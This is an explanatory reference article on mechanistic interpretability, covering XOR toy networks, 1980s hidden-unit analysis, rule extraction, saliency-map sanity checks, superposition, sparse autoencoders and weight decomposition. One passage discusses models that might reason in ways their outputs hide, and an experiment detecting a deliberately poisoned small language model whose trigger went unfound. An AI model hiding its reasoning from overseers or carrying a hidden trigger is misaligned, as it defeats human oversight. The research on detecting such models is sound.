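# Looking inside neural networks: mechanistic interpretability, Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and what makes an explanation satisfactory

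## What it means to look inside a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many multiplications and additions. For example, it might take the numbers that encode a photograph and produce a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". What the program does depends on its weights, the numbers it multiplies by. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Interpretability is the field in which researchers try to explain how a trained network gets from its input to its output.

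Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that aims to recover the procedure itself. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. Chris Olah coined the term, according to *Mechanistic?* (2024), and it first appeared publicly in a series of blog posts by OpenAI researchers between March 2020 and April 2021. Many papers have since used it for any inspection of a model's internals.

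A neural network is easy to inspect but hard to understand. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines. After training, the same students can look up every weight and compute every intermediate value. Yet Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic publishes its work in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, and still admits at the top of the front page that nobody really knows how modern language models work internally.

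Lillicrap and Kording argued that the complete description of a network is too long to understand and may not have a short version. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player needs only three rules to avoid ever losing. Nobody has found such a short list of rules for Go. A network that recognises objects has to learn many particular facts, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them, and these don't follow from any compact principle. Whether that rules out understanding a large network is an open question, but a very small one is easy to explain.

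### A network of nine numbers

Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons (the ones between input and output) and one output neuron. It computes "exclusive or", or XOR: the output should be 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Six weights and three biases specify the whole network:

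h₁ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 0)

h₂ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ − 1)

y = ReLU(1·h₁ − 2·h₂ + 0)

A neuron's activation is the number it produces on a given input. With only four possible inputs, all the activations fit in a small table.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network needs the nonlinearity to compute XOR. Without it, the three lines reduce to y = 2 − x₁ − x₂, which gives 2, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows. Other weights wouldn't help, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, and no straight line separates the two inputs that should give 1 from the two that should give 0. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron cannot compute XOR.

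Jurafsky and Martin set these weights directly. Training would start from random weights, run the examples through the network and measure the error. An algorithm called backpropagation would then work backwards through the layers to find how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent would move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle would repeat, often thousands of times.

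Weights that come out of this process look different. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* takes another small task, "if a then b else c" for inputs of 0 or 1, and first solves it by hand. One hidden neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1), comes on only when a and b are both 1. The other, ReLU(c − a), comes on only when a is 0 and c is 1. Either one pushes the output to 1. Then the chapter trains a network of the same shape, with 10,000 passes through the eight possible examples, and gets this:

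h₁ = ReLU(2.47a + 0.0000236b − 2.74c + 2.74)

h₂ = ReLU(3.62a + 4.01b + 0.228c − 3.84)

output = σ(−4.42h₁ + 6.64h₂ + 4.95)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The trained network is right to within 1%, though another training run could produce quite different weights. According to the chapter, even this example is difficult to explain, but it can be worked out with some patience. The constant 4.95 keeps the output near 1 by default, h₁ lowers it to near 0 unless a is 0 and c is 1, and h₂ raises it again when a and b are both 1. This method is correct, but a person would be unlikely to design it.

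The same gap between designed and trained weights also appears at a larger scale. Lillicrap and Kording had suggested that a test of real understanding would be whether people had a language for describing networks that was good enough to let them write a working one directly, with no training. In 2026 researchers at MIT found that GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, can do something like this for small networks. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with the computer game Breakout. Astra wrote the weights in a single reply, without running any code, and the resulting networks played well. In the network from the original MIT experiment, only 815 of the 20,486 weights differ from zero. Two language models translated the weights of one of these networks back into ordinary code without being able to run the network.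 The code chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions that the researchers tried.

Trained networks revealed much less. A Breakout network that had learned by trial and error used nearly all of its weights, most of them small. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games they had invented, Astra could tell from the weights where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, found a similar divide across 1,461 problems about small networks, such as repairing damaged weights or finding the largest output a network can give. Astra, which could analyse the weights with its own programs but not train anything, solved all 448 problems whose answer follows from the weights alone. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved weights that came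 from training, and 228 also depended on how the network behaves with real data that Astra had not seen. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's suspicion that much of what matters about a trained network lies in the world it learned from, though problems that depend on unseen data are also simply harder.

### The transformer

The small networks above are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), whose layers of neurons alternate weighted sums with a fixed nonlinear function. Large language models use a bigger design, the transformer, which includes MLPs. A later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes how it works. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, each of which adds to it. Each block has an attention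 layer and an MLP layer. Attention moves information between tokens. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" refers to the chicken, so the vector for "it" should draw on information from "chicken". If "tired" were replaced by "wide", it should draw on "road" instead. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel. A head scores how well each earlier token matches the current one, then adds up information from all of them, giving better matches more weight. The MLP layer then works on each token's vector separately. In the original transformer, the vector had 512 entries and each MLP had 2,048 hidden neurons. After the last block, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

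Every layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. At any point, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far, so a late layer can read what a much earlier one added. Elhage and colleagues noted that the stream does no processing of its own, and that one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model does. A single entry of the vector therefore need not mean anything by itself, which complicates the search for meaningful parts.

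### Inputs, representations and procedures

Someone who asks why a network gave a certain output may want any of three things, and the XOR network is small enough that we can give all three.

Someone trying to explain a neural network's output may want to know which inputs mattered. Take a network that computes XOR, which outputs 0 for the input (1, 1). Changing either input to 0 turns the output to 1, so each of them mattered. Changing both leaves it at 0. We can find this out without looking inside the network, and any other network that computes XOR would give the same results.

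Or they may want to know what the network's internal activations represent. In the table, h₁ is the number of inputs that are on, and h₂ is 1 only when both are. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical hidden activations. The hidden layer therefore doesn't preserve which input was on, and nobody could have learned that from the outputs.

This network counts the inputs that are on and subtracts two if both are. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) gives a different solution, one of infinitely many: ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). It subtracts each input from the other, replaces any negative result with zero, and adds the two results. This network agrees with the counting network on all four inputs, but unlike the counting network's, its hidden activations record which input was on. Their outputs can also differ between the four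 corners. At (0.75, 0.5), the counting network outputs 0.75 and the subtracting one 0.25. Training can lead to either. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) reports two trained networks of this same shape, with different weights, that output exactly those two values at that point.

Much of the field's history follows these requests. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) connect the many methods for scoring inputs with the question of why a model made one particular decision, and mechanistic interpretability with the question of how it solves a whole class of problems. They say people understand a network's decisions when knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. Someone who knows the procedure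 can predict the output at (0.75, 0.5), which they could not do if they knew only that both inputs matter.

### Ablation and faithfulness

Ablation is a way to learn what a component does by removing or neutralising it and seeing what changes in the output. The course slides *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025* (2025) define a component as important if changing or removing it changes the model's behaviour. Fixing h₂ at zero in the counting network changes the four outputs from 0, 1, 1, 0 to 0, 1, 1, 2. Only the last is wrong, which supports the reading that h₂ handles the case where both inputs are on. But a component can be removed in more than one way. Fixing h₂ at its average over the four inputs, 0.25, gives 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so three of the four outputs are wrong.

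Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the network computes. Suppose someone says the counting network compares its two inputs and outputs 1 if they differ. That sounds right and predicts all four outputs, but the network adds its inputs and never compares them. The explanation would suit the subtracting network much better. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and warn against mistaking one for the other. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse than no explanation in that case. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since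 any explanation simpler than the network has to leave something out.

There are two broad ways to get an explanation. Post-hoc interpretation means working out what a network does after it has been trained without regard for readability. Interpretability by construction means designing or training the model so that people can read its parts directly. Decision trees are an old example, and Sharkey and colleagues list Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a curve on each connection instead of a single weight, among the newer ones. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even when a model is designed to be readable, people should check whether its parts mean what they appear to mean, using the same tests that apply to post-hoc explanations.

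### Why people want this

Some of the interest is scientific. A network that predicts protein structure better than any tool people have designed presumably represents something about proteins that nobody has written down. Sharkey and colleagues hope researchers can learn it by studying the network.

There are also engineering reasons to look inside a network. A network can give correct answers for bad reasons, and accuracy figures won't show it. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model does well on photos of anglers with their catch but may fail on a fish in the water. An engineer who knows what the network relies on can find the fault before a user does. The same knowledge helps people decide whether to trust a network where mistakes could do serious harm.

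Researchers also worry that a model might reason in ways its makers don't want and its outputs don't reveal. Elhage and colleagues observed that developers and users keep finding unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour in large models years after training, and hoped that reverse engineering would expose such problems earlier. Sharkey and colleagues want to monitor models for internal signs of dangerous reasoning. For this, it helps to know what is wrong as well as whether something is wrong. When Goworek and colleagues had Astra look through the raw weights of small language models, it picked out a model they had poisoned during training in all 10 runs, but it never found the trigger for the bad behaviour or described the behaviour itself.

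## Early methods: hidden units, extracted rules and heat maps

Researchers began reading the weights of trained networks almost as soon as they could train hidden neurons. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) brought backpropagation to a wide audience and also explained what two of its networks had learned.

The smaller network had six inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons. Its output neuron was supposed to come on only when the input read the same forwards and backwards. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible inputs, the weights into one of the hidden neurons were

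14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

and the other hidden neuron had almost the same weights with the signs reversed. Weights in mirror-image positions cancel, so a symmetric input such as 101101 sends both hidden neurons a sum of zero. Both have a negative bias, which keeps them off, and the output neuron's positive bias then turns it on. An asymmetric input gives one hidden neuron a positive sum, and that neuron comes on and shuts off the output.

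The sizes of the weights matter too. They are roughly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so each of the eight possible left halves produces a different sum, which only its own mirror image can cancel. If all six weights had the same size, the input 100100 would also sum to zero and the network would wrongly accept it. This explanation covers every possible input and accounts for every weight, which is about as much as an explanation can do. But the network is tiny, and the task has a neat solution.

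### What hidden neurons came to encode

The other network learned about two families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each and the same pattern of marriages and children. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes this network at more length. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and had to turn on the output neurons for the right people, in this case both of Colin's aunts. Each person had a separate input neuron, so nothing in the input suggested that any two people were alike.

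The information about the first person had to pass through six hidden neurons. Hinton drew the 24 weights leading into each of them and looked for patterns. One neuron mostly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had labelled the people by generation or branch. Most of the neurons did not encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar representations.

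None of the six neurons encoded whether the first person was male or female, which surprised Hinton at first. The network probably didn't need this information, because a word like "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer. One of the neurons that received the relationship only predicted that sex. Hinton expected that the network would have had more reason to encode the first person's sex for a relationship like "spouse". What a network represents depends on what helps it do its task, which may not match the features a person would list.

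Hinton held back four of the 104 facts about the two families for testing. The network got all four right in one training run and three in another. In all four test cases that Hinton displayed, it also slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family, as one would expect if the families shared a code. But four facts make a small test, and Hinton named the role of only three of the six neurons. He inferred those roles from the weights and didn't remove neurons to check them.

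Two of Hinton's choices look modern. First, he shrank every weight by 0.2% after each training update, so only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. This made the weights easier to read, but Hinton trained the network for 1,500 passes, whereas 573 were enough to make the error negligible without the shrinkage. Second, he was careful about what a neuron "means". One can list the people who activate a neuron instead of saying that it stands for "old", which avoids arguing about whether the network understands old age.

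Hinton had designed the family trees and knew what a sensible solution would contain. Gorman and Sejnowski had no such knowledge when they trained networks to tell the sonar echo of a metal cylinder from that of a rock, in *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets* (1988). They used 208 echoes, each reduced to 60 numbers. The best networks classified about 90% of unfamiliar echoes correctly, compared with 82.7% for a method that copied the label of the most similar known echo.

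To find out how, Gorman and Sejnowski multiplied each number in an echo by its weight into a hidden neuron, which gave them a list of how much each part of the echo pushed that neuron up or down. They then grouped similar lists and studied a typical echo from each group. The hidden neurons seemed to respond to how wide a band of frequencies the echo covered and to how it built up and died away. A sonar engineer would recognise these properties, but a person still had to look at the groups and name them.

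### Turning a network into rules

In the early 1990s several groups tried to replace this kind of judgement with an algorithm that would turn a trained network into a list of if-then rules. One task in Towell and Shavlik's *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993) was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. Their initial rules, taken from the biological literature, were so strict that they recognised none of the 53 promoters in the data. Towell and Shavlik built a network whose neurons corresponded to the parts of these rules, trained it on examples, and extracted a corrected set of rules.

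Existing methods searched each neuron for every combination of inputs that was enough to turn it on. The number of combinations doubles with each additional input, and even a limited search produced more than 300 rules for each of two DNA tasks. Many of these rules were close variants of one another. For example, four separate rules for a conclusion A might together amount to "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} then A". Towell and Shavlik therefore looked for rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". They illustrated their method, M-of-N, with a neuron that has seven incoming connections, four weak and three strong, and comes on when its weighted inputs add up to more than 11.

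1. Group connections with similar weights. Here that gives a weak group of four and a strong group of three.
2. Replace every weight with the average of its group, 1.1 for the weak connections and 6.1 for the strong ones.
3. Remove any group that cannot affect whether the neuron comes on. One strong input plus all four weak ones comes to 10.5, which is too little, and two strong inputs alone make 12.2, which is enough. The weak group never matters, so it goes.
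4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds, since the earlier steps may have changed when neurons come on. This example doesn't need it.
5. Write what remains as a rule: the neuron is on if 6.1 times the number of active strong inputs exceeds 11.
6. Simplify the arithmetic. The neuron is on if at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs are on.

The method assumes that every neuron is either almost fully on or almost fully off. To name the rules, it also assumes that after training each neuron still means what it did in the readable rules the network was built from. Towell and Shavlik found that this was usually true of their networks. An ordinary network starts from random weights, so its neurons have no original meanings to supply the names.

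They measured success partly by fidelity, meaning how closely the rules mimicked the network they came from. In their second task, finding the boundaries of the DNA segments that cells cut out when making proteins, the M-of-N rules gave the same answer as the network on 93% of the training examples. The rules agreed with the network 95% of the time when it was right, but only 31% of the time when it was wrong. For promoters, they agreed on only 10% of the network's mistakes. Shared mistakes would be much better evidence that the rules work like the network than shared correct answers, because two students who know a subject will agree on most exam questions even if they think differently.

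Another reason for caution is that steps 1 to 4 change the network, so the rule in step 5 is an exact description of the changed version, not the original. In the second task, the rules even did slightly better than the original network on new examples, although the difference was not statistically significant. This is useful to a biologist who wants accurate rules, but it is also a sign that the rules differ from what the original network does.

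*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classified these methods by how much they use the network's internal structure. Decompositional methods, such as M-of-N, extract rules neuron by neuron. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a closed box and learn rules from its inputs and outputs. Some methods combine the two approaches. Fidelity became one of the standard criteria for judging the extracted rules, and the online overview *Understanding the data* lists it alongside accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility.

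Craven and Shavlik treated the network as a closed box in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, queries the network and grows a decision tree that imitates its answers. The queries can use invented examples as well as real ones, so TREPAN doesn't run out of data, and it doesn't need the neurons to be either on or off. But it reveals nothing about how the network works. The counting and subtracting XOR networks from the previous section would both yield the rule "1 if exactly one input is on", with perfect fidelity on the four possible inputs. Fidelity in this sense therefore doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

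### Heat maps

Neither kind of rule suited the image networks of the 2010s, which had millions of weights and took raw pixels as input. A rule about one pixel means little. Sharkey and colleagues describe a shift to methods that score how much each input contributed to a single decision. For images, researchers display the scores as a heat map, or saliency map, laid over the picture.

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient. Backpropagation can run all the way back to the image, and it then gives how much the score for "dog" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

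saliency of pixel i = |∂(score for "dog") / ∂xᵢ|

At the point (0.75, 0.5), this formula gives both inputs a saliency of 1 in both XOR networks. The scores are correct, since each output changes by as much as either input does. But raising the first input lowers the counting network's output and raises the subtracting network's, and taking the absolute value hides that difference.

A gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes, which may barely affect a network whose output is already close to certain. Other methods try to get around this. Integrated gradients starts from a blank input, moves in a straight line to the real one and adds up the gradients along the way. The resulting scores add up exactly to the difference between the two outputs. But there can be more than one reasonable way to measure how much an input contributed. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in the counting network,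 each input first raises the output and then lowers it by the same amount, so both score zero, even though switching off either one would flip the answer. LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of an input and fits a simple weighted sum to the network's responses. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, credit it with helping people judge which of two classifiers is better.

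Heat maps often look convincing, but a bright area that follows the outline of a bird does not prove that the network recognised the bird by its outline. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. This destroys the network's ability to recognise anything, so a map that explains that ability should change a great deal. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

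Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarser map from a late layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its pictures barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the later layers. The method discards negative signals on the way back to the image, which makes the pictures crisp. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without training.

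If a heat map stays much the same when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones, it cannot explain what the network learned in training, however good it looks. This is a serious problem for the methods that failed the test, but not for heat maps in general. Some similarity between the maps is to be expected, since the image and the network's basic design stay the same. If a photograph contains one object on an empty background, there may be nothing else for any map to highlight. Passing the test is not enough to make a method trustworthy, because a map can depend on the weights and still mislead. Some newer kinds of explanation later failed comparisons with random networks too.

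Even an accurate heat map leaves a lot unexplained. Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, a network that matches images with text. People could make it classify an apple as a phone by sticking a label that said "phone" on the apple. A heat map would highlight the label but wouldn't explain why it affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers who looked inside the network found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

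### Circuits and the word "mechanistic"

That work on CLIP grew out of a programme that Chris Olah and colleagues launched in *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (2020). They proposed to study neural networks the way biologists study cells, by looking closely at small parts. The essay claimed that networks consist of features, such as "there is a curve here", and that the weights connect features into circuits, which can be read as small algorithms. It also claimed that different networks tend to learn similar features and circuits.

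One of their examples was a neuron in an image network that detected cars. Its incoming weights were positive for windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part, and negative for windows in the lower part. Hinton had read weights the same way in a network thousands of times smaller. The method works only if one knows what the incoming neurons detect, so Olah and colleagues collected several kinds of evidence for each neuron. For curve detectors, they looked at the photographs that activated a neuron most, generated images to activate it even more, and drew artificial curves at different angles. They also set a curve detector's weights by hand, following their own explanation, and the result behaved much like the original. Lillicrap and Kording had proposed nearly the same test of understanding a year earlier. Some neurons were harder to explain because they responded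 to several unrelated things.

The name "mechanistic interpretability" set this work apart from heat maps, which many researchers had come to distrust, but people soon disagreed about what the term covered. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguished four uses. In the strictest technical use, it means explaining a network through its causal mechanisms, and in a looser one it means any study of a network's internals. In the two cultural uses, it means either any work from the community that formed around Olah's research and AI safety, or interpretability research in general.

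Sharkey and colleagues give mechanistic interpretability a technical meaning, the study of the mechanisms that let a network generalise. Kästner and Crook take theirs from the philosophy of biology. For them, a mechanistic explanation describes how a system's parts work together to produce its behaviour. Researchers find it as they would for an organism, by identifying parts, locating their functions and intervening on them. The parts don't have to be neurons.

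The 1986 account of the symmetry network qualifies as mechanistic interpretability on either technical meaning of the term. It identifies the parts, explains how they interact and predicts the output for inputs nobody has tried. It doesn't qualify on the community-based meaning, because the community formed more than thirty years later. The choice of definition matters because researchers who define their field by its members can easily overlook what others have already found.

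## Choosing the parts: neurons or learned features

The 1986 symmetry network is easy to explain because each of its two hidden neurons has one job. Olah and colleagues wanted to explain much larger networks neuron by neuron, but some of the neurons they found seemed to have several jobs. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image network from the mid-2010s, responds to cat faces and also to the fronts of cars. This makes its weights hard to interpret, because a strong positive weight from this neuron to a later one could mean that the later neuron detects something about cats, something about cars, or both.

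A neuron like this is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Language models have them too. One neuron in a small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If most neurons are like that, a list of what each one responds to won't explain much about how the network works, and researchers need to find better parts to study.

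### Three features in two dimensions

A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to see whether this could happen. Each network had to compress a list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then recover the features.

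Take three features, A, B and C, and room for only two numbers. We can draw each feature as an arrow on a flat page. Three arrows on a page can't all be perpendicular to each other. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is to spread them evenly, so that their tips form an equilateral triangle:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store an input, the network adds up the arrows of the features that are present. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored vector by that feature's arrow, entry by entry, and adds the results. A ReLU then turns negative numbers into zero. (The real toy networks also learn a bias, which doesn't matter here.)

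| Features present | Stored vector | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the other two features get false readings of −0.5 because their arrows are not perpendicular to A's. The ReLU removes this interference here, and the network recovers the input perfectly. When A and B are both present, each reduces the other's reading by half. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the network recovers none of them.

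So the arrangement works well if features rarely occur together. If three features occur independently, two or more coincide half the time when each is present in half of all inputs, but only about 0.7% of the time when each is present in 5%. In the second case, the network can represent the third feature with little interference. Elhage and colleagues found that when features were common, their trained networks represented only the most important ones, in perpendicular directions. As features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, for example five in two dimensions, arranged in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never did this because they couldn't remove the interference.

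Neither of the two stored numbers stands for a feature. The first goes up for A and down for B or C, so anyone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic. A large network has much more room to store features this way, because a space with thousands of dimensions has far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues designed the features themselves and made them rare, and wrote that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

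A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, as the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a network has two neurons and stores two features in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other because their directions are perpendicular. A researcher would only need to look along the diagonals to tell them apart.

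### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does store features in overlapping directions, someone has to find those directions before reading anything. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train for this purpose. Its input is a vector of activations, x, from one place in the original network. The SAE turns x into a much longer list, f, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

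f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is a direction, and together the columns form a dictionary. The output x̂ is a constant plus a sum of a few dictionary directions, each multiplied by its entry in f. Training minimises this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many entries at once, and λ sets how strongly. The dictionary directions have a fixed length, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the entries smaller. After training, researchers look at the texts for which each entry is largest and try to name what those texts have in common.

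The penalty causes errors even when the dictionary is perfect. Suppose x contains exactly one unit of one dictionary direction, and λ is 0.2. The loss is lowest when the entry for that direction is 0.9 instead of 1, because the smaller entry reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Some later SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the largest entries.

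Rewarding sparsity can also produce features that the network doesn't have. In the triangle example, the stored vector for "A and B" is (0.5, 0.87). An SAE whose dictionary contains only A, B and C needs two entries to rebuild it, for a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary also had a direction for "A and B", the SAE would need only one entry, for a penalty of λ. The SAE would then have a feature for the combination, although the network stored A and B only as separate features. Researchers also see feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one feature into several narrower ones, so the list of features depends partly on the dictionary size they choose.

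### What the autoencoders leave out

One way to test an SAE is to replace the network's real activations with the SAE's output. If the SAE has captured everything, the network should work as before. In a 2024 post, Lucius Bushnaq (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made it about as good as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This loss in performance comes from one SAE at one layer, and studying how features interact requires several SAEs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, cite a similar figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, where replacing a single layer with an SAE that had 16 million dictionary entries left the model as good as it had been after 10% of its training.

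This gap was easy to miss because most papers reported it as a change in loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Late in training, reducing the loss even slightly takes a huge amount of computing power, so a small rise can mean that the SAE has missed a lot. Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to Bushnaq that this seemed true. He guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway, but added that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

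In March 2025 Nanda's team published negative results from a practical test of whether SAE features help detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations fitted to labelled examples, did the job almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests that weren't in its training data. Probes that could use only a few SAE features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests, where one would expect the features to help most if they were the concepts the model itself uses. The team made SAE research a lower priority. The result doesn't rule out other uses, since an SAE might reveal something nobody had thought to look for, which a probe can't do.

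SAEs can also give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random, according to Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. A convincing name for an SAE feature is therefore weak evidence that the network learned that feature. The paper's title refers to a brain-scanning study in which the standard statistics of the time seemed to show a dead salmon responding to pictures of people.

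Even a direction in a model's activations may not correspond to a single concept. Researchers can often change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, a method called steering. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. Hewitt also found two vectors that each worked for one task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated one. If a direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should only strengthen that concept. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show how often a model's ordinary activations behave this way, but they do show that researchers can't assume a direction stands for one concept.

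### Taking the weights apart

An SAE describes activations but explains little about how the weights produced them. Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability work, have tried to split up the weights themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, writes each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures how much of one direction is present in its input and adds a proportional amount of another direction to its output.

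The XOR networks from the start of this reference show why this might be useful. In the counting network, the weights into the hidden layer form a single piece that measures x₁ + x₂ and sends the result to both hidden neurons. In the subtracting network, they also form a single piece, but it measures x₁ − x₂ and sends the result to the two neurons with opposite signs. We can see from these pieces that one network adds its inputs and the other compares them.

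For a language model, nobody knows the right pieces in advance, so VPD has to learn them. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter for any given token. A helper network gives each piece an importance score between 0 and 1. VPD then removes unimportant pieces in many combinations and checks that the model's output stays the same. It tries different combinations because two pieces might cancel each other out, in which case removing both would change nothing even though removing either one alone would. VPD picks some combinations at random and searches for others that change the output most.

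Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They found about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model used an average of 205 per token. They understood some of these well enough to edit the weights and change how the model predicted emoticons.

But the decomposition is far from exact. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents their method marked as important, the model performed as well as it had after roughly a tenth of its training. This is about the same as the GPT-4 figure for SAEs, although here it applies to the whole model instead of one layer. A short search for harmful combinations changed the output only moderately, but a search eight times as long found combinations that changed it drastically, so some subcomponents that looked unimportant did matter. Some subcomponents also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending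 on whether their input was positive or negative.

### The case for going back to neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. This matters because sparsity was a main attraction of SAEs, and using neurons avoids training a second network and the reconstruction errors that come with it.

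In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made a much stronger claim in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had worked with Olah on the early examples of polysemantic neurons and now argued that researchers, including the two of them, had misread those examples. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

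A neuron in most current language models multiplies two weighted sums, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign counts as a separate pole. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative therefore counts as two poles with one job each. This is reasonable because later layers can use the sign to distinguish the two jobs, but a claim about 90% of poles is weaker than the same claim about 90% of neurons.

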